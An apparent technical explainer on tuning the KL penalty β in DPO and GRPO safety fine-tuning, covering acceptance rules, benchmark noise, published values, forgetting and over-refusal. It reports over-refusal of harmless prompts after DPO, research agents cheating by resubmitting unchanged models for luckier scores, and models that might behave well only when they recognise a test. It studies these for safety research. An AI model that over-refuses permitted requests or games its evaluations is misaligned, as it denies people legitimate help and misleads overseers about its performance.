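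Because C is an average, very different losses can produce the same F. The scores below are invented:

| Skill | Reference | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70 | 68 | 71 |
| Science questions | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 58 | 61 |
| Code | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| Instruction following | 75 | 73 | 61 |
| **Average** | **67** | **65** | **65** |
| **F** | | **2** | **2** |

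Setting A might lower every score slightly, while setting B ruins instruction following but makes small gains elsewhere that offset most of the loss in the average. In Shen and colleagues' DPO run, the model lost an average of 4.3 points across six tests of general ability, reasoning and coding, while its AlpacaEval score alone fell by 18.3.

Subtracting F from R hides even more. Kim and colleagues choose data to maximise R − F, so a one-point gain in preference accuracy offsets a one-point loss in capability. Few developers would accept that trade-off for every skill.

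### When a low attack success rate means nothing

A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. It can also get there by writing nonsense, since nonsense contains no usable instructions. The other tests tell these models apart from a safe and useful one:

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | GSM8K | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | Very low |
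| Writes nonsense | About 0% | Depends on the judge | About 0% | Very low |
| Safe and useful | Low | Low | As before training | As before training |

Both failures occur in practice. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01, the quality of their DPO model's answers collapsed, and they no longer considered its attack success rate informative about safety. In the jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues, a limit on over-refusal required models to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests. Methods that broke this limit closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on HarmBench, while methods within it closed 29%. Some of the models that broke the limit complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

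Developers can catch the most obvious nonsense without a judge. Chen and colleagues count a response from their larger models as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct. Fluent but useless text passes this check, so developers still need the judged-quality test.

### Why preference accuracy does not show what a model will write

Preference accuracy only compares the probabilities of two stored responses. The model writes nothing.

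In an invented example, a stored refusal starts with a log-probability of −30 and the stored harmful answer it is paired with starts at −28. Training lowers them to −50 and −80. Preference accuracy rises because the model now ranks the pair correctly, even though the refusal has become about 485 million times less likely, which is severe likelihood displacement. Both stored responses have negligible probabilities, so in practice the model will write something else, which could be a better refusal, a harmful answer in different words or gibberish.

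Published results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show that a model can often refuse harmful requests and still score badly on stored preference pairs. Kim and colleagues measured its preference accuracy on harmlessness pairs before training it further and got 45%, which is below chance. Shen and colleagues found that the same model withstood 84% of jailbreak attempts, though they used different prompts. One likely reason for the low accuracy is response length, since summed log-probabilities tend to be higher for shorter responses, whatever they contain.

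Training metrics can also mislead developers about skills. In Pollanen's runs, higher preference margins went with lower scores on reasoning tests. Preference accuracy is still a useful check that the model has learned something from the pairs. To make R measure safety, developers can calculate it from the defence success rate, which is based on written answers, instead of preference accuracy. On that definition, the DPO run by Shen and colleagues had an R of 13.9 points.

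### Noise and the smallest detectable drop

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so its score is only an estimate. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Suppose the reference model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}=0.032,\qquad 1.96\times 0.032=0.064.$$

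The interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The smallest drop in the trained model's score that can be distinguished from noise depends on how one compares the two scores.

The crudest rule counts a drop only if the two models' intervals do not overlap. A better one calculates a single interval for the difference, which extends 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) to either side, and checks whether it excludes zero. Better still, one can use the fact that both models answered the same questions and look only at those that exactly one of them got right. If these make up a share d of the test, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(d/n). The table gives the smallest observed drop that counts under each rule, for a reference score of 70% and d = 10%:

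| Questions | Separate intervals | Interval for the difference | Question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.7 points | 9.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 | 8.0 points | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

Halving the detectable drop requires four times as many questions. The evaluation will miss a true drop of exactly the size in the table about half the time. A drop must be 1.3 to 1.4 times that size for the evaluation to detect it 80% of the time.

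Adding more test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same β but different random seeds, which change the order of the data, produce different models. Suppose three seeds score 58, 61 and 64. The average is 61, but its 95% interval extends about 7.5 points to either side. Five seeds with the same spread would narrow that to about 3.7 points. A two-point difference between single runs at two values of β is therefore weak evidence that either value is better.

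Picking the best of many runs biases the reported score upward, because the top score is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their own results, each of which is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of their agents exploited it by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which happened in 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed. A developer who tries ten values of β and reports the best result introduces the same bias unintentionally. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts removes most of the bias.

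### Writing the acceptance rule in advance

A rule that rejects a model only when its loss is statistically significant favours small tests. With few enough questions, almost any model passes. It is safer to accept a model only when the data rule out a loss larger than the developer is willing to tolerate. A rule of this kind might read as follows, with thresholds that each developer would set for the product in question:

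- The attack success rate is at most 5% on each set of harmful prompts.
- The over-refusal rate is at most two points above the reference model's on each set of harmless prompts.
- For every skill separately, the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below three points.
- In a blind comparison, a judge prefers the trained model's open-ended answers to the reference model's at least 45% of the time.
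- Each condition holds for the average of at least three seeds.
- Among the settings that pass, the developer takes the one with the lowest attack success rate. If none passes, the thresholds stay and the data or the method changes.

Setting B in the invented example fails on instruction following, although its F is only 2. Setting A loses two points on every skill, so it passes the three-point limit only if the interval extends less than one point beyond that loss. With the question-by-question comparison, this takes about 3,800 questions per skill. A model with no measured loss would need about 430. Developers who have only 200 questions can't enforce a three-point limit and should either write down a looser one or find more questions.

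### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that their acceptance rule could miss capability drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. In their main experiments, the agents worked on ten safety problems, one at a time, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested capabilities on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these lay entirely below the starting model's, the crudest of the three comparisons above.

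All ten winning methods passed, but all ten lowered the IFEval score, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. One also lost 10 points on GSM8K. No single drop was significant under the rule. However, if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten IFEval scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The runs were not fully independent, since they shared five starting models and the same prompts, but a real loss of instruction following is still a much more likely explanation than chance.

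In its public summary, Anthropic says the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but acknowledges that they may have harmed abilities nobody measured. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the winning methods as preserving general capability. The later version changed this to "largely preserves", and its appendix explains that the capability check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that nothing changed.

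Chen and colleagues added a limit on over-refusal when they moved to larger models, including an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. They also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests. These experiments were research runs, so they do not show how Anthropic approves a model for release.

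Most rejected models failed the over-refusal limit. On GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 73 of the 340 models that the agents submitted and the researchers could score failed a check, 69 of them for over-refusal. The best model that passed scored 21.6 on a combined measure of progress across ten kinds of harm, where 100 would be perfect. The best model overall scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 84 of 90 rejections involved over-refusal, and 24 involved a loss on GSM8K. The winning model met the over-refusal limit by 0.001 on the ten-point scale, which Chen and colleagues say is within measurement noise.

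## Choosing the strength by a sweep

A sweep trains several models that differ only in β and gives each one the same tests. Developers choose β this way because nobody can work out from the data alone how far a run will drift or what the drift will cost. A workable procedure for safety fine-tuning is:

1. Start from values that other developers have published for the same algorithm and the same version of the loss.
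2. Train about five models, with each β roughly three times the one before.
3. Keep the starting model, data, learning rate, number of steps and random seed the same in every run.
4. Measure the KL divergence that each finished model has reached.
5. Plot the attack success rate against each capability score, with one point per model.
6. Train the two or three most promising settings again, with at least three new seeds each.
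7. Apply the acceptance rule to the averages over seeds, then test the chosen model on prompts that played no part in the search.

With three settings and three seeds in the second round, this takes 14 training runs.

The β values in a sweep should grow by a constant factor because β acts through its reciprocal. A DPO pair loses most of its influence at a log-ratio gap of about 3/β, so β values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 correspond to gaps of 300, 100, 30, 10 and 3 nats. Five evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 0.5 would cover only gaps from 30 to 6 nats. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses threefold spacing, with 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for two other models.

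If the best value is the lowest or highest one tried, the range was too narrow. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) began with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 for every model size, then added 0.08 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Published values

DPO appeared in May 2023, and Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that people needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked.

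The usual starting point for regularisation strength in DPO is now 0.1. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the DPO manual for the open-source training library TRL, lists it as the default without giving a reason. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends starting there and notes that higher values are more conservative. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses 0.1 for the plain DPO run it compares with a new method.

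*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, sets β to 5. This penalty is not fifty times as strong, because Olmo 3 uses a length-normalised loss, in which the preference margin is

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here |y| is the response length in tokens. Dividing by the length makes the log-ratios much smaller, so β has to be larger. A β of 5 acts like 0.25 in the ordinary loss on a 20-token refusal, and like 0.017 on a 300-token harmful answer.

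Normalisation also keeps the margin at zero when every token in both responses loses the same amount of log-probability, even if the responses differ in length, so this uniform drop is not mistaken for progress. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss, also with a β of 5, on the older OLMo 2.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a GRPO example with a β of 0.001, taken from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Shen and colleagues use the same value for safety training.

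| Source | Method | β | Learning rate | How the value was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | DPO | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Library default |
| Thinking Machines | DPO | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Advice to users |
| *GAW-PO* | DPO | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Fixed, for a comparison run |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Fixed |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Fixed |
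| Shen and colleagues | GRPO-style | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Sweep on safety and capability |

Only Shen and colleagues describe a sweep of β that scored safety. The Olmo 3 team instead swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because performance rose to a peak that varied by task and then fell. In their recipe, these two settings determine how far training moves the model. The reasoning model ("Think") was trained with the same β as the Instruct model but less than a tenth of the learning rate.

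A regularisation strength chosen for one loss does not carry over to another. *GAW-PO* also uses 0.1 for IPO, explaining that the IPO paper gives no recipe for training language models. At that value, IPO's target log-ratio gap is much smaller than the gap DPO pushes towards.

Descriptions of β can also mislead. The TRL manual calls β the strength of the preference signal in one place, but says elsewhere that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. AWS says β controls how strongly the model enforces preference rankings. A customer who wanted firmer refusals might therefore raise β and get a model that had changed less. AWS accepts values from 0.001 to 0.1, so its most conservative setting, 0.1, is TRL's default.

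The best-known values from closed developers are for PPO and date from 2022. OpenAI's usual coefficient for InstructGPT was 0.02, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001. Closed developers generally do not disclose the β used for the models they sell now, whether they swept it, or how much capability they were willing to lose. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models with DPO, but this does not show how the company itself trains them.

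### How the learning rate can hide the effect of β

Lowering β at a fixed learning rate does not always let the model move further from its reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and five seeds per setting. The KL divergence was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 nats per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, as expected from a stronger penalty, but at β = 0.0005 the model stayed close to its reference.

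Kruzhilov explains the peak by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, which depends on the noise, the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run. The log-ratio gap at that point is

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau.$$

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the model doesn't train. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ. A denser sweep gave a τ of about 0.0006, which puts the training threshold at β = 0.0012 and the peak gap near β = 0.003. For that τ, the formula predicts 59% of the peak gap at β = 0.01 and 11% at β = 0.1.

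Adam and similar optimisers mask much of this effect, but Kruzhilov saw the same weak updates with AdamW when β was very small. His experiments trained small add-on matrices in models of up to about 4 billion parameters and did not test safety, so the exact position of the peak is of little use for other setups, but his plot of KL divergence against β is worth copying. If the lowest β gives a smaller divergence than the next one up, the model has probably stayed near the reference because its steps were too small. In that case, its undamaged capabilities are not evidence that a weak penalty is harmless.

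TRL does not log the KL divergence during DPO training, so the developer has to sample answers from each finished model and calculate it. The sample should include ordinary prompts as well as harmful ones, because drift on ordinary prompts is unintended. TRL logs the preference margin multiplied by β, so dividing it by β gives the log-ratio gap.

The DPO loss cannot replace these measurements. It depends only on β times the gap, so a gap of 20 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained models at these two values, with the learning rate twice as high for the smaller β, and their loss curves nearly coincided. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. He proposes a rescaled loss,

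$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}\right),$$

which starts at zero for every β and has the same optimum as the ordinary DPO loss. Runs that have moved different distances then show different losses. He does not claim that it trains better models than DPO with a well-chosen learning rate.

Developers differ on whether to search the learning rate and β together. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* combines three learning rates with three values of β, which takes nine runs for each model size. Tuning the learning rate first and then β takes fewer runs, but the resulting β may be best only at that learning rate. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose a learning rate with β fixed at 0.2, then varied β and found 0.2 slightly better than the alternatives. That could be because the learning rate already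 suited 0.2. Retraining with the best β at half and at double the learning rate would check for this with two more runs.

The score used to choose the strength also matters. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) searched β from 0.01 to 0.5 and selected by accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which does not measure what the model will write.

### A choice worked through with real numbers

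Shen and colleagues' method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), uses no preference pairs or safety labels. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and a GRPO-style algorithm rewards those with lower entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token. This can improve safety because the starting models had already been through safety training, and their refusals tended to have the lowest entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy per token was 0.48 in safe answers and 1.16 in harmful ones.

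They tested safety with 100 harmful requests, each disguised by 20 jailbreak methods. For capability they used BBH, a collection of 27 hard reasoning tasks, and HumanEval. Their account of the sweep does not name the model, but the results at β = 0.001 match those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose scores before training are in the first row:

| β | Defence success rate | Attack success rate | Share of the largest safety gain | BBH | HumanEval |
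|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 15.7% | | 70.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 5.6 points lower | 3.7 points lower |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 96% | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 91% | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 60% | No higher than at 0.005 | No higher than at 0.005 |

A β of 0.005 has the best capability scores and keeps 91% of the largest safety gain, but it leaves more than five times as many unsafe answers as a β of 0.0001. At the same success rates, a million jailbreak attempts would produce 17,000 unsafe answers with 0.005 and 3,000 with 0.0001. Both the percentage of the gain and the number of remaining failures are accurate descriptions, but the number of failures is closer to what an attacker would experience.

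A plot of safety against capability rules out a penalty strength of 0.01, because the model trained at 0.005 is safer and at least as capable. The other three settings lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither safety nor capability can improve without a loss in the other.

The example acceptance rule from the previous section narrows the choice further. Its 5% limit on attack success rate also excludes 0.01. It rejects any value that lowers a skill by at least three points, which excludes 0.0001 because of its loss on BBH. Of the two remaining values, the rule selects the one with the lower attack success rate, 0.001. Shen and colleagues also use 0.001 for their main results.

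The model at 0.005 scored only 0.3 points higher than the one at 0.001 on each capability test, which is about half a problem on HumanEval's 164. The safety difference is somewhat more convincing. If all 2,000 attempts count equally, the model at 0.001 failed on about 18 and the one at 0.005 on about 34. However, these attempts reuse the same 100 requests, so they contain less information than 2,000 independent ones would. There is also no mention of repeated seeds in the account of the sweep. The next step would be three new runs at each of the two values.

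Shen and colleagues do not specify whether they measured the losses at 0.0001 from the untrained model or from the run at 0.001. This hardly matters for BBH, but it does for HumanEval. If the 3.7-point drop is from the 61.0 scored at 0.001, the model would be only 1.8 points below its score before training.

A more serious gap is that the sweep, as Shen and colleagues describe it, includes no over-refusal score, so none of these models can be approved under the rule yet. The models may well over-refuse. One of the study's scoring methods only looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and Shen and colleagues suspect that the model at 0.0001 had overfitted to refusing. If so, it could have lost some of its points on BBH by refusing harmless questions rather than by reasoning less well. They also report that training beyond 30 steps made models slightly safer but increased the risk of over-refusal,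 so they took all their results at step 30, and their preferred β applies to that stopping point.

The size of β's effect in 30 steps is somewhat surprising. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt so that they typically differ by about 1, and at β = 0.01 the penalty for a full nat of divergence is only a hundredth of that. The account of the sweep does not give the KL divergence each model reached, which would let readers check whether the penalty caused the differences in safety or the runs differed for other reasons.

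### Thirteen values of β and a narrow band

Pollanen tested β more densely, using 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1, six of them from 0.006 to 0.015. He trained three base models of about 7 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Every run started from a fresh copy of the base model and used the same learning rate and number of steps. His results suggest that a coarse sweep can miss a good setting, so the threefold spacing recommended above may be too wide.

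He measured capability with 14 fixed items: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resisting false claims and two on negation. Each item's score is the average log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. As with preference accuracy, the models don't generate any text.

In the main Mistral sweep, the average logic score was negative at most values of β and positive only at 0.008 (0.16), 0.010 (0.04) and 0.012 (0.15). At 0.009, within this band, it was −0.06. Pollanen calls the band a "logic-positive pocket" and compares its edges to a phase transition, such as water freezing. LLaMA-2's logic scores stayed negative and barely changed, while Qwen's changed smoothly.

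The band looks much less impressive when the three logic items are examined separately. Mistral favoured the correct answer to one syllogism at every β, to the other only at β = 0.001, and to the ordering problem at none. It therefore ranked one item out of three correctly within the band, as it did at every other β except 0.001. At 0.001 it ranked two correctly, yet the average logic score there was −0.65, the lowest in the sweep. The average changes sign because the sizes of the three differences change, and it is a poor guide to how many problems the model gets right.

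Pollanen also ran GSM8K, which does require written answers. Mistral's accuracy peaked at β = 0.02. He describes this as a benchmark gain that hides a loss of reasoning, because the logic scores there were "strongly negative". However, the logic score in his table for that value is −0.02. The table also has no row for the untrained model, so readers cannot tell at which values of β training helped or harmed.

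His best-known number is a correlation of −0.91 between the preference margin and the logic score in LLaMA-2, across the 13 values of β. A developer who picked the model with the highest margin would therefore have picked one of the worst at logic. In Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how large the change is. Since LLaMA-2's logic score was almost flat, the loss in logic was probably small. The result is still a good reason not to select β by the preference margin.

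#### Seeds and training history

The strongest part of the study is its evidence on random seeds. At β = 0.006, Mistral's logic score had a standard deviation of 0.13 across five seeds. That is almost as large as the highest score in the band, so one run per value cannot reliably locate the band's edges. At β = 0.01, the score for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main sweep, but the average over five seeds was −0.75. LLaMA-2's logic score varied far less, with 1/27 of Mistral's variance at β = 0.006. Pollanen recommends at least three seeds near any apparent peak, but three may be too few for a model as variable as Mistral.

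He then tested whether the order of training matters. One group of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for another 200 at 0.01. Both groups had five seeds, and both ended at the same β:

| Score | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

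Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher β causes damage that remains after β comes down, and calls this hysteresis. However, the second group also trained for twice as long. He argues that the extra steps make the loss more striking, since more training might have helped. But longer preference training usually means more drift, and could plausibly have caused the loss by itself. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. The sample is also small. A second statistical test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave a p-value of 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value it can give with five pairs.

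The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Capability Traps in DPO*, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting in its summary for general readers, whereas the January preprint reported lasting damage to logic and formatting. The formatting result is therefore more consistent, and the change from logic to mathematics suggests that a handful of items per category is too few to establish which abilities suffer.

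None of the 14 items measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study cannot show which β is best for safety training. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and had not had supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes before DPO. Pollanen's results are weak evidence that β values near 0.01 are risky for every model. For someone running a sweep today, they are mainly a reason to test more values around an apparent optimum and repeat those runs with new seeds.

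### Another result at 0.01

Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, found 0.01 to be the best of five values. His method, Selective-DPO, calculates the loss from only the 40% of tokens that it ranks as most important. He trained a model with half a billion parameters and scored it on two tests of open-ended answers:

| Test | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
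|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate | 18.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.15 | 7.34 | 7.28 | 7.19 | 7.06 |

Both scores rise and then fall as the penalty increases, as expected if a weak penalty lets the model drift too far and a strong one stops it from learning. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so at win rates near 20% the 95% interval for a difference between two models is about ±5 points. The 4.6-point lead of 0.01 over 0.1 is just inside that interval, and its lead over 0.02 is well inside it. The two tests agree, which makes the overall pattern more believable than either test would alone.

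This result has little bearing on safety fine-tuning. Dong had no safety score, and he mentions that scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell. His reference model in this sweep was also a separate model with 10 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of the one being trained, rather than a frozen copy of the starting model. A larger β therefore keeps the small model closer to a stronger model's behaviour, which may help or hurt but does not protect the small model's original capabilities.

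Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO model, by contrast, collapsed at 0.01. They used ordinary DPO on a different model and different data, with a frozen copy as the reference, so the two results do not contradict each other. A developer who takes 0.01 from Dong for an ordinary DPO run should include 0.03 and 0.1 in the sweep and check the quality of the written answers first.

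## How capabilities break when the penalty is too weak

When a model trained at a low β fails a capability test, you can rarely tell why from the score alone. The model may have forgotten unrelated skills, started refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or learned to exploit errors in the reward. DPO may also have made even the preferred responses less likely. A weak penalty allows all of these problems, but they can occur separately, and a higher β helps more with some than with others.

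### Forgetting unrelated skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and some with GRPO, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all their earlier skills, while the supervised models lost much more. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

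Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task. They tested this most thoroughly in a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whereas the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

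The divergence was averaged over the starting model's outputs, whereas safety training usually averages it over the trained model's outputs. In the small network, the usual method did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

Another experiment suggests that drift matters more for forgetting than the training algorithm does. In the digit task, any even label was correct for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues identified the set closest to what the network already produced and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

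Their language-model GRPO runs had no KL penalty, yet the models drifted little. The proposed explanation is that GRPO is on-policy. It learns from answers the model has just written, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives with noticeable probability. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model towards answers from another source, however unlikely the model was to produce them.

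GRPO also differs from supervised fine-tuning in learning from bad answers, so the researchers tested whether this kept it close to the starting model. An on-policy method that did not learn from wrong answers stayed about as close as GRPO did. SimPO, a preference loss that learns from stored good and bad answers, drifted about as far as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that learning from stored bad answers does not by itself reduce drift. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, so the result does not show how much DPO's β would have helped.

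In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion and tested the KL penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. GRPO produced similar gains and forgetting with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. They therefore attribute most of the protection against forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty.

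When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a bigger model's answers to MMLU questions, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks. Training on MMLU with GRPO instead raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points, with no measurable loss on the other tasks. Supervised training on Countdown lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO training on Countdown left it at 42.0%.

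KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Its correlation with the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. Individual runs show why:

| Model and training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU, its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU, a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
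| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU, GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Llama 1B, Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | None (0.6-point gain) |

The correlation pools different tasks and models, and each divergence is estimated from 100 examples, so this is a harsher test than comparing many runs on one task. But even among the three MMLU runs, the one with the largest divergence did not show the most forgetting. A developer can use KL divergence to compare runs on the same data, but a limit in nats that was safe for one dataset may be far too loose or too strict for another.

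Neither study trained a model on safety data. *Retaining by Doing* used two safety benchmarks only to test whether training on other tasks eroded existing safety. Both studies rewarded checkable answers, such as a correct sum. Refusals differ because the same few sentences can answer almost any prompt. Safety training may also have to move the model further. In a simulation with simple bell curves, *Retaining by Doing* found that on-policy learning also began to cause forgetting once the target was far from anything the model already did. A prompt that the reference model answers safely one time in a thousand could be such a case.

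The evidence suggests that the penalty strength β matters more in DPO than in GRPO. A model trained with GRPO stays close to the reference model partly because it learns from answers it has just generated. Ordinary DPO uses stored pairs of answers, and only β, the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the model drifts.

Forgetting usually shows up as fluent but wrong answers to non-sensitive questions. A developer can check for it by adding worked examples to the prompt and sampling several answers. Adding worked examples restored the supervised InstructGPT model's score on DROP. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that had seemed lost.

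A multiple-choice score below chance can also suggest that a model is failing to give valid answers. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained DeepSeek-7B with DPO on safety data, its MMLU score fell from 31.2% to 19.7%. Lost knowledge alone would not explain a score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid letter.

### How over-refusal spreads to harmless prompts

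A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden vector, and prompts with similar wording tend to have similar vectors. Suppose training changes only the last layer, which turns this vector into a score for each possible next token. A training step that raises the score of "Sorry" after a harmful prompt also raises it after every other prompt whose vector overlaps with the harmful prompt's vector, in proportion to the overlap.

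The numbers below are invented. They assume that training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by 3 or by 6, and that the other prompts receive a share of that increase equal to their overlap:

| Prompt | Overlap | Refused before training | After a push of 3 | After a push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | 1.0 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| How to kill a computer process | 0.7 | 1% | 8% | 40% |
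| Translate a sentence into French | 0.1 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The second half of the push cuts unsafe answers from about 5% to 0.2%, which a developer may well want, but it also raises the refusal rate on the computer question from 8% to 40%. Over-refusal is hard to notice early in such a run because it rises slowly at first, then steeply just as the remaining safety gains become small.

A weaker penalty lets fine-tuning move the model further towards refusal. The preference data may not correct this, because a dataset made up only of harmful prompts contains no pair in which the helpful answer is preferred.

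Published results follow the same pattern. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models on general instructions, then with DPO on about 27,000 safety examples. Averaged over the eight models, DPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 39.6% to 4.8% but raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts from 1.9% to 31.7%. With IPO, which gives the log-ratio gap a finite target, the refusal rate was 4.0% but the attack success rate was 26.3%.

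Given one of the harmless prompts, a request for the steps to create a "harmless virtual virus for educational purposes", the DPO-trained Mistral model refused, calling this malicious and illegal. It repeated the refusal word for word, then recommended some educational websites. The model apparently responded more to the word "virus" than to the rest of the request.

Over-refusal and forgetting did not go together:

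| Model | OR-Bench refusals, before and after DPO | MMLU, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 1.7% → 34.6% | 69.9% → 70.2% |
| Mistral | 1.8% → 45.4% | 58.4% → 57.2% |
| OLMo-3 | 2.4% → 31.5% | 64.0% → 57.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 2.0% → 11.1% | 64.3% → 58.1% |

Qwen-3 kept all its measured knowledge but refused a third of the harmless prompts. Gemma-2 lost six points on MMLU, although it refused the fewest harmless prompts of the eight models. A developer who checked only MMLU would have approved Qwen-3 and rejected Gemma-2.

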